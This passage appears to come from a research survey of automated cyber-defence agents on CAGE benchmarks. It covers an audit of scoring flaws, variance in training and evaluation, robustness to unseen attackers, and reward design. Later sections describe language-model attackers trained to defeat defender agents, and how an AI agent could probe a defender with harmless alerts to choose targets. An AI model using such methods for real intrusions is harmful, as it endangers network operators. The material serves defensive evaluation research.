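The average E covers the observations and belief states that occur during operation. K is zero if the candidate predicts the observations perfectly, and grows as its predictions get worse. The true model doesn't have to be among the candidates. The proof requires that the network stops changing, that every candidate starts with a positive probability, and that each possible observation has a positive probability under at least one candidate. It also requires some technical conditions on how smoothly the probabilities vary.

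The model that best fits the alerts may still lead to poor actions. If two candidate models predict the same observations for every action taken so far, the update cannot distinguish them, even if they make different predictions for an action the defender has never tried. COL learns from its own actions, but it does not choose them to distinguish such models.

A second theorem shows that, within the conjectured model, the rollouts never do worse than the base strategy. If the conjectures also predict the next ℓ steps correctly, the gap between the rollout strategy's cost and the optimal cost is at most 2γ^ℓ / (1 − γ) times the corresponding gap for the base strategy. With γ = 0.99, one step of lookahead gives a factor of 198, the same as in the rollout planner's bound, and ten steps give 181. The factor falls below 1 only at 528 steps, so the bound guarantees little for a practical search.

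### Results with revised models

In simulation, COL needed 5 time steps to identify which of two planning distances the attacker was using and 18 to determine whether the network had 9 or 12 clients. When the number of clients changed at every step, COL's estimate never settled.

Computing time grew with the number of possibilities:

| Candidate planning distances | Candidate network models | Minutes to converge |
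|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 39.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 137.3 |
| 1 | 192 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 192 | 194.6 |

Uncertainty about the attacker took more computation to handle than uncertainty about the network. This is probably because COL has to simulate the attacker's own planning, and the computation needed for that grows exponentially with the planning distance. PPO took 9.2 minutes to learn a response to an attacker with a fixed strategy, but Hammar and colleagues say that such times are not directly comparable because the methods solve different problems.

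In one simulation, every model the defender considered was wrong, because the attacker's true chance of success was 100% and the candidates ranged only from 0% to 80%. As the theorem predicts, COL's probabilities concentrated on the best-fitting candidate.

Hammar and colleagues also ran COL on the digital twin, where it decided which internet addresses to block. They compared it with two settings of Snort, an intrusion detection and prevention system. One blocked traffic that triggered high-priority alerts, and the other blocked traffic that triggered medium-priority alerts. COL and the high-priority setting blocked the least client traffic, while COL and the medium-priority setting blocked the most attacks. COL also adapted when the pattern of alerts changed at step 50. But its two candidate models exactly matched the patterns before and after the change, so the test did not show how COL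 copes when the true model is not among its candidates. The attacker also simply attacked at every step.

*Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification* (Hammar and Li, 2025) combines Bayesian learning with belief quantization, which, like belief aggregation, uses a finite set of beliefs.

*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a planner that infers the sequence of actions behind an attack and uses it to predict how recovery will proceed. The planner first decides which component to recover, then how to recover it. For a network with five components, its belief state needs only 35 probabilities instead of one for each of about 34 billion combinations. This reduction relies on the assumption that recovery progress on one component is independent of progress on the others, which would fail if, for example, a restored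 web server needed a database that was still offline.

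## What does a benchmark score measure?

A benchmark is also a model of a network, and a fault in it affects the score of every defender tested on it. Rice and colleagues audited CAGE-4 by reading the code of the simulator, the evaluation script and the two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They then reran both defenders and recorded the actions each agent carried out at every step and, in some runs, which machines the attacker controlled. The audit is a preprint, and its results apply only to CAGE-4.

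### Reproducing the reference scores

Rice and colleagues reproduced both published scores. They ran each defender four times, with 100 episodes per run and a different random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices) each time.

| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

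A team that only monitored scored −6,592.68, so both defenders prevented at least 97% of that loss. But the intervals are about 20 points wide, and only 4.65 points separate the top two entries on the CAGE-4 leaderboard (−113.81 and −118.46).

KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, it was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. None of the four teams above it released its code, so later researchers compare their work with the defenders they can run, KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

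H-MARL Expert, which appeared after the competition in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024), would have come third. It uses a hand-written rule to choose between two trained policies, one for recovery if a host shows signs of compromise and one for investigation otherwise. H-MARL Meta, a version that learned this choice, scored only −181.62. The best published results on CAGE-4 therefore all come from defenders that use some hand-written strategy.

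### Orders to a busy agent

CAGE-4 requires an agent to finish one action before starting another, but the simulator doesn't enforce this rule or report an error when an agent breaks it. If an order arrives while the agent is busy, the simulator discards the order and records that the agent slept. The organisers have confirmed that they intended this behaviour.

The simulator still deducts one point for a Restore order that it discards. If an agent orders a Restore and repeats the order on each of the next four steps, while the first is still running, the simulator restores one machine and the team loses five points.

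The standard observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy, so an agent that relies on it has to keep track of how long its own actions take. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem by reading the busy status from another part of the simulator. KEEP then makes no decision until the agent is free, and H-MARL Expert blocks every action except Sleep. Rice and colleagues switched off these checks without retraining either defender:

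| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restore orders sent to busy agents, per episode | 102.58 | 145.98 |

(The scores with the check differ slightly from the reproduced ones because each comes from a single run of 100 episodes.)

Discarded Restores explain the whole loss for H-MARL Expert. Its losses more than doubled even though its agents carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes with and without the check. For KEEP, the charges came to 103.45 points, and the remaining difference of about 4 points is consistent with chance. The two defenders are 50.89 points apart with their checks on and 4.49 points apart without them.

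A published defender has probably lost orders in this way. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tested a language model on CAGE-4 without offering it a Sleep action. In a sample of 499 decisions from one episode, the paper reports a group of 101 in which the model typically noted that a decoy deployment was still in progress but ordered an Analyse anyway. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any such order that reaches a busy agent.

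The Restore charge also makes up much of the score of a defender that waits its turn. KEEP orders 77.46 Restores per episode, and the charge for them makes up 41% of its losses. H-MARL Expert orders 37.20, and the charge makes up 27%. Without the charge, their scores would be −109.86 and −99.23, so about 40 of the 51 points between their actual scores come from how often they restore machines. This calculation only removes the charge from the existing scores, and both defenders might behave differently if Restores carried no charge.

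Readers can use the one-point penalty for each Restore to check other results. HC-MARL, a hierarchical defender from 2026, reportedly scored −146.2, but its paper also lists about 230 Restores per episode in another test. The penalty for that many Restores would subtract about 230 points, more than the entire reported loss. Rice and colleagues conclude that either the score leaves out the penalty or HC-MARL restored far fewer machines in the scored runs.

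### Chance in the choice of actions

KEEP's policy assigns a probability to each action, then picks one at random using those probabilities. The challenge's evaluation script sets the seed for the simulated network but not for these choices, so the same command can produce a different score each time. When Rice and colleagues repeated a two-episode test, KEEP scored −196.5 and then −181.

To measure the effect, they ran KEEP four times on the same 100 simulated networks, changing only the policy's seed. Scores for the same network varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the networks themselves differed with a standard deviation of 21.03. The policy's random choices therefore account for this share of the variance:

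59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

This share includes the different reactions those choices provoke from the attacker and the users. It is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes vary far more than the rest. Without the five most variable episodes, the share falls to 72%.

The same numbers give the standard error of a score averaged over 100 episodes:

√((59.39² + 21.03²) / 100) ≈ 6.3 points

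In four runs, identical copies of KEEP differed by as much as 14.9 points. A single evaluation of KEEP will usually land within about 12 points of its long-run average. If the top entries on the leaderboard vary as much, one evaluation of each can't show which is better.

Always choosing the most probable action removes the randomness in action selection, but it lowered KEEP's score from −187.32 to −552.22. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states how the policy chose its actions.

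Rice and colleagues found another problem in KEEP's copy of the evaluation script. When it runs episodes in parallel on 12 processes, it creates at most 12 different episodes and repeats each one eight or nine times, so a reported average over 100 episodes could cover only 12 starting situations. Rice and colleagues know of no published score that was produced this way.

### Chance in training

The standard error of 6.3 points comes from repeated tests of one trained policy, so it doesn't show how the score might change if someone trained the same design again. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP after finding several faults in its training program. The program never set the seeds of the processes that play the episodes, began every training episode from the same network layout, and used only five of the 25 episodes it generated for each update.

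The researchers fixed the first two faults and trained three copies of KEEP from scratch for 2,000 updates each. They continued to use five episodes per update, as the original program does. They then tested each copy in four runs of 100 episodes:

| Copy | Mean score | Difference from the released KEEP |
|---|---|---|
| First | −316.72 | −125.4 |
| Second | −218.71 | −27.4 |
| Third | −189.97 | +1.4 |

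The best and worst copies are 126.7 points apart, although they differ only in their random seeds. Three copies are too few to estimate the usual spread accurately. The first and third were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have brought the scores closer together. The released version of KEEP has no record of how long it trained or how its developers selected it. Another group retrained KEEP for Trident, a framework for attacking trained defenders, and reported a score of −202.34, close to the original.

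Small choices in the training program can also have large effects. KEEP's program checks whether an agent is busy, skips the steps when it is, and adds the rewards from those steps to the agent's next decision. Rice and colleagues compared this with a version in which the agent chose an action at every step and was penalised for discarded Restores. They trained four pairs of policies, each pair starting from the same weights, and tested all of them with the busy check on.

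After 100 updates, the policies trained without the check scored higher in all four pairs, by an average of 1,213 points. From 200 updates onward they scored lower in all four, and at 400 updates the average gap was 250 points. A researcher who compared the two versions after 100 updates would therefore have chosen the one that later did worse. The researchers could not separate the possible causes, which include the charges, the extra decisions and the way the program assigns rewards to actions.

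### What counts as a correct recovery

A score doesn't separate damage from disruption, so Singh and colleagues also reported each defender's recovery precision, the share of its recoveries that were on compromised machines. In their tests, H-MARL Meta and an ordinary team of PPO policies scored almost the same, −181.62 and about −180. But H-MARL Meta's precision was 61%, compared with 27% for the PPO team, which carried out more than seven times as many unnecessary recoveries. Operators would probably prefer H-MARL Meta for that reason.

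Recovery precision depends on what counts as a correct recovery. Rice and colleagues applied two definitions to the same set of KEEP's Restores. Under the first, a Restore is correct if the attacker had access to the machine just before the Restore finished, and KEEP's precision is 45.6%. Under the second, a Restore is correct if the defender had received an alert about the machine since the machine's last recovery, and KEEP's precision is 71.6%.

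The second definition is lenient because false alarms triggered by ordinary users count as evidence until the defender acts on them. In one test against the standard attacker, an average of 38% of the defenders' machines had an outstanding alert at any time. The attacker was present on 28.5% of those machines, compared with 20.8% of all the defenders' machines, so an outstanding alert was only a weak sign of compromise.

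The result also depends on which actions count as recoveries. Singh and colleagues count both Restore and Remove and check them against the true state of the network. On that basis, KEEP's precision is about 33%. H-MARL Expert's published precision is 73%, and Rice and colleagues measured 75% when they reran the original test.

High precision doesn't guarantee a good score either. The audit tested a scripted rule that overrode KEEP to restore machines known to be compromised. In that test, 65.2% of restores were correct, but the score was 333 points worse than KEEP's because the rule sent hundreds of orders to busy agents.

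### How far ahead is ACDZero?

Rice and colleagues did not rerun ACDZero. Their measurements still help to interpret its results, but the comparisons that follow are inferences.

If ACDZero's and KEEP's scores each have a standard error of 6.3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 8.9. ACDZero's lead of 43.65 points is almost five times that, so the trained ACDZero policy is probably better than the released KEEP policy against the standard attacker.

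It is less clear that ACDZero's training method is better. The 126.7-point range among the retrained copies of KEEP is almost three times ACDZero's lead, and Li and colleagues don't say how many times they trained ACDZero. If its results vary as much between training runs as KEEP's did, the lead could easily be due to chance. But ACDZero may train more consistently, and part of KEEP's range may come from copies that had not finished learning. To settle the question, researchers would need to train both defenders several times under the same conditions.

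The figures for KEEP in the ACDZero paper raise another doubt. Li and colleagues probably took KEEP's score from the leaderboard, since the two match to the last digit, which would be unlikely if they had run a new test. They also report a standard deviation of 21.07 without explaining where it came from, while Rice and colleagues measured standard deviations of 49 to 83 over the same number of episodes.

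They also don't compare ACDZero with H-MARL Expert, which Singh and colleagues had published more than a year earlier. Both papers report averages over 100 episodes against the standard attacker:

| Measure | ACDZero | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −150.03 | −129.53 |
| Clean hosts | 82% | 81% |
| Hosts where the attacker lacks root access | 98% | 99% |
| Steps to recover | 46.2 | 44.8 |
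| Recovery precision | 71% | 73% |
| Successful attacks on services per episode | 1.28 | 0.88 |

H-MARL Expert scored 20.5 points better than ACDZero and is ahead on every other measure except clean hosts, though often narrowly. Its lead in score is about 2.7 times the standard error, again assuming that ACDZero varies as much as KEEP. Nobody has tested the two side by side, and another training run of either could reverse the order. The top two leaderboard entries also scored better than ACDZero, so the published results don't support calling it the best defender on CAGE-4.

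The precision figures in this table may not be comparable, because Li and colleagues don't define a correct recovery. They give KEEP a precision of 61%, which matches none of the audit's three figures for it (33%, 46% and 72%). They also give ACDZero a precision of 71% and an error rate of 32%, but the two should add up to 100%.

The number of Restores is also missing, so ACDZero's entire lead over KEEP could have come from ordering 44 fewer Restores per episode, with no change in the attacker's success. Fewer interruptions would be an improvement, but they would not show that ACDZero stops more attacks.

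ACDZero's much larger lead over PPO, about 447 points, may also have more than one cause. Li and colleagues attribute PPO's poor result to its fixed list of inputs. But their PPO baseline used one of the challenge's standard interfaces, which leaves out the busy status. Unless they added a check for it, PPO was probably issuing orders that were discarded and being penalised for the Restores among them.

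Singh and colleagues trained a team of PPO policies that also read a fixed list, and the team scored −179.8, slightly better than KEEP. The researchers blocked orders to busy agents and gave the policies more information. A memory of past alerts improved the team's reward by 12%, records of malicious files by a further 42%, and records of contacts with decoys by another 11%. Much of PPO's disadvantage in the ACDZero paper may therefore come from limits on what the policy could observe.

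### What a comparable result must disclose

Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE-4 results, including the leaderboard and ACDZero's results. None gave enough information to compare its scores reliably with others. They recommend that every published result should state:

- the exact trained policy and version of the code, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy;
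- how the policy chose its actions, the seeds for the network and the policy, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures;
- the scenario and the scoring rule, including what counts as a correct recovery;
- the attacker;
- whether action counts refer to orders or completed actions, how many Restores the defender ordered and completed, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

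Papers use the symbol ± for different measures of spread. Trident reports ±1.42 for KEEP, which is the standard deviation of three averages over 500 episodes each. ACDZero's ±19.85 appears to describe differences between single episodes, so the smaller number doesn't mean that KEEP behaves more consistently.

This list is enough to compare two trained policies, but not two training methods, because it doesn't require more than one training run. In their guidelines, Hicks and colleagues recommend several independent training runs with different seeds, along with confidence intervals. They also recommend measuring what happens on the network, such as which hosts the attacker reaches and where the defender acts. Training optimises the reward, so a high reward can't show whether the reward was a good measure of defence.

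### Designing a better test

Several of the audit's proposed repairs to CAGE-4 are simple. The simulator could reject orders to busy agents, show each agent when it is busy, and penalise only the Restores that it accepts. The evaluation script could set the policy's seed and record the reward and the true state at every step. In a separate open report, the project's users note that the script adds up the rewards returned by each team's own interface code. A team could therefore alter its score without changing how it defends the network.

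Repairs also have a drawback, because new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones. In 2024, after an earlier report about Restore penalties, CAGE-4's maintainers said they would probably leave the code unchanged for this reason. Releasing a corrected test under a new version number would let researchers use it and still identify scores from the original.

Hicks and colleagues divide the difference between a simulator and a real network into two parts. One is how accurately the simulator reproduces machines, users and attackers, and the other is how the designer turns the defence problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Discarded orders belong to the second part, so a more realistic simulation of the machines would not fix them.

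They recommend giving actions realistic durations and letting different actions overlap. CAGE-4 does this to some extent, but it breaks two of their other recommendations by allowing invalid actions and hiding the consequences from the agent. They also ask designers to justify the length of an episode. Some attackers stay in a network for months before they act, and an agent trained on short episodes can't learn about consequences that come after the episode ends. If the attacker and defender take turns, designers should test whether the order of play affects the result.

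Hicks and colleagues warn against observations that include "magic" information no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a complete list of compromised machines. They also warn against showing the agent less than a human operator would see. They cite Cyberwheel, a simulator that builds its observations from existing detection tools, as a good example. Simulated users also matter, because a defender trained without realistic user activity may learn to stop attacks by blocking legitimate traffic.

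The paper recommends starting with the smallest problem that preserves the important decisions, checking it against real software, and then adding detail. NASimEmu, for example, lets researchers run the same agent in a fast simulator and on virtual machines and see where the results differ. These recommendations focus on networks with one defender. They are based on the experience of people who build such environments, and the paper doesn't test whether following them produces defenders that work better on real networks.

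## Do these defenders hold up against attackers they were not trained on?

Almost every score so far comes from a defender facing a scripted attacker that it trained against or had in its simulator. Such a score is an average over one opponent. Let V(π, α) be the mean total reward of a defender's policy π against an attacker α. The benchmark measures V(π, α₀), where α₀ is the standard attacker. The defender's worst case is

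min V(π, α), taken over all possible attackers α

This minimum can't be higher than the benchmark score, but it can be far lower.

If a scripted attacker rarely or never enters a situation, the defender's behaviour there has almost no effect on its score. Suppose the scripted attacker reaches the backup server in one episode out of 100 and does 500 points of damage there. A defender that ignores the server loses only 5 points per episode on average, which is less than the standard error of KEEP's score. Against an attacker that reaches the server every time, the same defender would lose 500 points per episode.

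Testing against more attackers helps only if one of them exposes a weakness. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight other scripted attackers, seven of which were easier than the standard one. KEEP's scores against the eight ranged from −98.52 to −205.66. Its average over all nine attackers would be about −136, better than the −187.32 it scored against the standard attacker alone, so a tester could easily have concluded that KEEP was robust.

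### An attacker that concentrates on disruption

Rice and colleagues then wrote a tenth attacker by hand, without training or search. It can take the same actions as the standard attacker, but it gains root access sooner, disrupts services more often and keeps returning to machines it already controls.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Impact-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1,115.65 |
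| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 |

Both defenders lost about six times as much against this attacker. Scores were also noisier, but KEEP's standard error of about 32 points is small compared with the drop of 928.

The defenders hardly changed their response. KEEP ordered about 77 Restores per episode against the standard attacker and 74 against the impact-focused one, while H-MARL Expert went from 37 to 41. In a related test, in which a scripted rule assisted KEEP, each attacker was present on about a fifth of the defended machines. This suggests that most of the extra damage came from what the impact-focused attacker did with the machines it held, rather than from controlling more of them.

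Tests of milder versions support this explanation. Faster escalation and more frequent disruption lowered KEEP's score only to −316.62. Rice and colleagues then made the attacker increasingly likely to return to machines where it had root, and the score fell to −325, −539, −773, −928 and −1,116. About 86% of the extra loss therefore appeared only once the attacker had this preference. KEEP takes almost 59 steps on average to recover a machine, according to the ACDZero paper. The standard attacker picks its next target at random and often leaves a compromised machine alone during that time, so slow recovery lowers the score less than it does against an attacker that tends to return.

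A more destructive attacker should lower any defender's score, so some of the loss is unavoidable. But the audit's figures imply that a simple rule, if always told which machines were compromised, would score about −275 against the same attacker. No real defender has that information, but the result shows that the available actions are enough to contain most of the damage.

More training recovered little of the loss. Rice and colleagues continued training the released KEEP policy against the impact-focused attacker in three separate runs, and its score improved by about 26, 72 and 109 points. When they trained and tested it against one of the milder versions, its score rose by 70 points in one run and fell by 52 and 124 in the other two. Longer training might have recovered more.

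### Attackers trained against the defender

A hand-written attacker tests only the weaknesses its author thought of. Two studies from 2026 instead trained attackers by reinforcement learning. They are separate projects, although Nathaniel Bastian is an author of both.

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used a language model with 7 billion parameters to plan the attacks. The model read a summary of earlier attacks and wrote a strategy for a whole episode. A second model turned the strategy into a program, which ran against the defender in a simulator. Rewards for the attack's progress trained the planning model to write more damaging strategies. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each defender.

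The study tested four teams of defenders on CAGE-4: a retrained copy of KEEP, H-MARL Expert, a second H-MARL variant and a team of ordinary PPO policies. For comparison, it also used the same language model without training and a PPO-trained attacker that chose its actions one at a time.

| Defender | Standard attacker | Untrained language model | PPO attacker | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
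| KEEP, retrained | −202.34 | −498.74 | −311.11 | −2,083.68 |
| H-MARL Expert | −132.63 | −598.09 | −271.88 | −849.85 |
| Second H-MARL variant | −940.87 | −1,701.01 | −314.52 | −2,241.72 |
| PPO team | −171.09 | −435.84 | −262.13 | −1,716.73 |

Each score is a mean over three runs of 500 episodes. The trained language model did the most damage to every team. Even the untrained model did more damage than the standard attacker, although its scores exclude runs in which its program failed. The trained model's scores include such runs.

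Masukawa and colleagues report an average performance loss of 628%, the mean of four percentages ranging from 138% for the second H-MARL variant to 930% for KEEP. The four teams' combined losses rose from 1,447 to 6,892 points, which is 4.8 times the original total.

H-MARL Expert lost about as many points to the trained attacker (849.85) as to the hand-written one (842.76). The two results aren't independent, because Rice and colleagues described their attacker in the format that Trident uses for its strategies. KEEP lost nearly twice as much to the trained attacker as to the hand-written one, so its drop to −1,116 was not its worst case. The Trident results don't show that −2,084 is its worst case either, because an attack can only show that a defender's worst case is at least that bad.

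H-MARL Expert was the least affected in absolute terms in both studies. This may be because its hand-written rule for choosing between policies is harder to exploit than a learned one, but neither study tested this explanation.

Masukawa and colleagues also attacked a PPO defender in Cyberwheel, a different simulator, where its mean reward fell by over 99%, from 4,574.59 to 35.70. This drop is hard to compare with the CAGE-4 results because Cyberwheel rewards the defender when the attacker falls for decoys, and the trained attacker learned to abandon targets that looked like decoys. The defender could therefore lose much of its reward without suffering equivalent damage. The PPO attacker reduced the reward further, to −66.35, so the language model wasn't necessary for this result.

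These attackers could practise against the same defender they would face in the test, an advantage a real intruder may lack. The code for KEEP and H-MARL Expert is public, but a company could keep its defender private. Secrecy may not help much, though, because both defenders still lost six times as much to the hand-written attacker, which was not trained against either of them.

### A high compromise rate

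*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026), the other study, tested H-MARL Expert on CAGE-4. It did not test the commercial products its title refers to, which coordinate security tools and run automated responses. A language model periodically set the attacker's goal, and a controller trained with PPO chose each action.

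The main measure was the share of 200 episodes in which the attacker compromised at least one host through its own exploits.

| Attacker | Episodes with a compromise |
|---|---|
| Small general language model with trained controller | 200 |
| Cybersecurity language model with trained controller | 188 |
| Best language model alone | 60 |
| Trained controller alone | 0 |

Eight of the 14 language models tested alone never compromised a host. When tested without a language model, the controller failed because it learned to repeat a single scanning action. Shaikh and colleagues had designed its rewards for use with a language model and did not retune them for this comparison.

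A compromise in every episode may not be much worse than H-MARL Expert's usual performance. Against the standard attacker, it leaves an average of 19% of hosts compromised, so presumably most of those episodes include a compromise too. Shaikh and colleagues compare their attackers with one another but not with the standard attacker, and they don't report the defender's score. Their results are good evidence that combining the two methods makes a better attacker, but they don't show how much H-MARL Expert's defence weakened.

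### None of the defenders searched

All the defenders in these tests rely on trained policies, and none uses tree search. Li and colleagues tested ACDZero only against the standard CAGE-4 attacker. On CAGE-2, C-POMCP faced only the direct and exploring attackers, and its simulator included both.

Search could help a defender respond to a new attacker, provided the simulator models that attacker. With a simulated attacker that kept returning to compromised machines, for example, the search would find that leaving them compromised led to large penalties. The planners in the CAGE-2 tests gained a similar advantage when decoys stopped working and someone updated the simulator. But a defender meets a new attacker before anyone has modelled it, and until someone updates the simulator, the planner chooses actions based on the old attacker.

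A planner that averages over a script's choices can also be vulnerable to an attacker who chooses deliberately. In Go, the search tree contains the opponent's moves, and the search favours the replies that are best for the opponent. C-POMCP instead treats the attacker's moves as chance events in the environment. Suppose that waiting loses 2 points if the attacker keeps exploring and 60 if it disrupts the server, while a Restore loses 8 points either way. If the script disrupts the server 5% of the time, waiting loses 4.9 points on average, so the planner waits. That is the right choice against the script, but the planner would lose 60 points each time against a real attacker who always disrupts the server.

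If a planner assumed the worst reply from the attacker, it would restore the machine and lose at most 8 points in this example. But against the scripted attacker, it would lose 3.1 points more per decision than a planner that waits. An attacker could also provoke it into overreacting, as with Miehling and colleagues' worst-case defender. The planner also considers only the replies its search has simulated, so it could miss a worse one.

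Another approach is to train the attacker and the planner together by having them play against each other. Nyberg and Johnson's *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* cites a 2021 project that did this with a variant of AlphaZero, the game-playing program that preceded MuZero. This exposes the planner to more than one attack script, but an outsider could still practise against the finished planner and look for mistakes it makes repeatedly.

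### Choosing better training opponents

In early experiments, presented at a 2023 workshop, Nyberg and Johnson tested whether trained policies can handle unfamiliar attackers. They used an attack graph in which the defender could block individual steps but incurred a penalty for doing so. One scripted attacker explored the graph at random, another level by level, a third branch by branch, and a fourth along the shortest path to each target. The researchers trained one PPO policy against each attacker and another against a random mixture, then tested every policy against all the attackers.

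The policies carried over to new attackers, but some attackers were much better to train against than others. The policy trained against the level-by-level attacker had the best score against its own opponent but did significantly worse against the rest. Training against the branch-by-branch attacker produced the worst score against the training opponent but much better results on average against the others, so a high training score may simply mean that the opponent was easy.

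Training on a mixture of attackers brought no clear benefit in this test. The researchers averaged each policy's rewards over all the attackers and found no significant differences, except for the policy trained against the level-by-level attacker.

Nyberg and Johnson also tested a fixed rule that blocked a step as soon as an alert suggested that the attacker had taken it. The rule works the same way against any attacker. In a separate test on larger graphs, it outperformed the trained policies on every graph with more than 20 steps. The problems were still small, with episodes of about nine time steps in the test of different attackers, and none of the attackers learned from the defender's behaviour.

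### Switching between policies

A defender can also try to recognise what the attacker is doing and change its policy to match. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built such a defender for CAGE-2 using a behaviour tree, a control program made up of small tasks. At each step the tree starts at the top and works down, and whether each task succeeds, fails or is still running determines which comes next. In this defender, some tasks deploy decoys, one identifies the attacker's current strategy, and another uses a trained component to choose the response.

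The researchers found the tree's structure with genetic programming, which makes random changes to candidate programs and keeps the ones that work best. To save time, they ran this stage on a simplified game in which a firefighter with limited visibility tries to contain a spreading fire.

The defender then faced an attacker that began by exploring the network and switched at a random time to the direct route. The defender's average reward was 39% better than that of a leading CAGE-2 method. Some earlier defenders also matched their policy to the attacker, but they chose it at the start of the episode, so a later change of strategy could leave them with the wrong policy.

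The test attacker switched between two strategies that the designers already knew, and only the timing of the switch was unpredictable. A defender that must choose between those two strategies will misclassify a third unless it can also recognise that neither fits.

A planner with a belief state might detect an unfamiliar attacker by calculating how probable each new observation is under its model. If the observations stay improbable for many steps, the model is probably wrong, and the defender could call for help or fall back on a cautious policy. But this check depends on the attack looking unusual. The impact-focused attacker uses the same actions as the standard one, so each alert it causes would look familiar. Only the pattern of alerts over time would reveal it, and the attacker could do considerable damage before that pattern became clear.

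### Attackers with new capabilities

A new attacker may also have actions that the defender has never encountered. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) adds two such actions to CAGE-2. One floods a machine's services with traffic, which can disrupt them or distract the defender. The other is a stealthy exploit that monitoring detects only 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

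A planner that still used the old, higher detection rate would underestimate the chance of an exploit when no alert arrives. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that the attacker has just exploited a machine, and there is no alert. Ignoring false alerts, the old rate would reduce that estimate to 0.6%, because at that rate an exploit would almost certainly have triggered an alert. The correct rate would reduce it only to 9%. A longer search wouldn't fix this error, because every simulation would start from the wrong estimate.

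No script exists for using the new actions well, so Potteiger and colleagues first train an attacker to use them against an existing defender. Because the original CAGE-2 reward gives little credit for the early stages of an attack, they use a behaviour tree to reward the attacker for progress through each stage. They then retrain the defender against the resulting attackers.

Potteiger and colleagues report that this made the attackers more successful than training with the original reward. Retraining then significantly improved the defender's reward, and the defender remained effective against the original scripts. This result is more encouraging than KEEP's small gains from further training, although the two studies used different challenges and methods. Someone still has to anticipate a new capability and add it to the simulator before the defender can train against it.

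### AI agents as attackers

The language models in these attack studies are weak compared with the most capable systems of 2026. Trident's planning model has 7 billion parameters, and the best model that Shaikh and colleagues tested alone has 32 billion. That model's 30% success rate is therefore not a good estimate of what current AI agents can do without a trained controller.

Masukawa and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, as evidence that AI agents can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. The attackers in CAGE-2 and CAGE-4 choose from a short, fixed list of actions, and their exploits work only on weaknesses that the simulator's designers included, so they can't discover new ones.

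Trident's attacker is more flexible than these scripts, but it also has to write its program before the episode begins. The program can react to events it was written to handle, such as a failed exploit, but the language model can't revise the strategy until the episode ends. An AI agent that stayed involved throughout an intrusion could change its plan in response to the defender. For example, it could set off a few harmless alerts, see which machines the defender restored, and choose its next target accordingly.

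## How do rewards and built-in limits shape what a defender does?

A planner picks the action with the best average reward in its simulations, so anything the reward leaves out, such as an office losing its email for an hour, has no effect on the choice. Hicks and colleagues describe the goal of network defence as minimising disruption by attackers while keeping normal operations going, and a reward has to combine both in one number. Designers can penalise downtime in the reward, set limits that apply regardless of the reward, or do both.

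### The price of a Restore

Suppose the reward function deducts 1 point for a Restore and 10 for a missed compromise, and the belief state gives a machine a 15% chance of being compromised. Waiting loses 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points on average, so the planner restores the machine. If its probabilities are accurate, 85% of the Restores it makes in this situation interrupt a clean machine, but restoring is still the right choice under these penalties.

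If the designer prices a Restore at 2 points, waiting becomes cheaper and the planner leaves the machine alone. In this simple case, the planner restores a machine whenever

probability of compromise > cost of a Restore / cost of a missed compromise

Doubling the penalty for a Restore therefore raises the threshold from 10% to 20%. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* proves that a threshold rule is also optimal in a problem where a defender repeatedly decides whether to recover a machine.

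When the penalty for an action changes, a planner can use the new value at its next decision, while a trained policy has to be retrained. Either way, someone has to choose the penalty, and users of a benchmark may not know what it is. For example, CAGE-4's penalty for Restore is unlisted.

### Five rewards compared

Most cyber-defence simulators use dense rewards, which combine penalties for many states and actions and give feedback at almost every step. A sparse reward is zero except in a few situations. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared dense and sparse rewards in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, using two simulators. Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator, which they set up as a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines. MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE-2, which they used with the direct attacker.

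| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the office subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised machine | Not tested |
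| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | The standard CAGE-2 reward |

The researchers trained 25 policies with PPO for each combination of reward, network and order of play, and tested them over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They repeated the comparison with DQN.

Total rewards can't be compared across different reward functions, so Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines instead. They counted during each step and again at its end, then used the higher count. The count at the end alone would miss a machine that the attacker took and the defender restored within the same step. They also measured the average result in the worst 5% of cases and the consistency of training.

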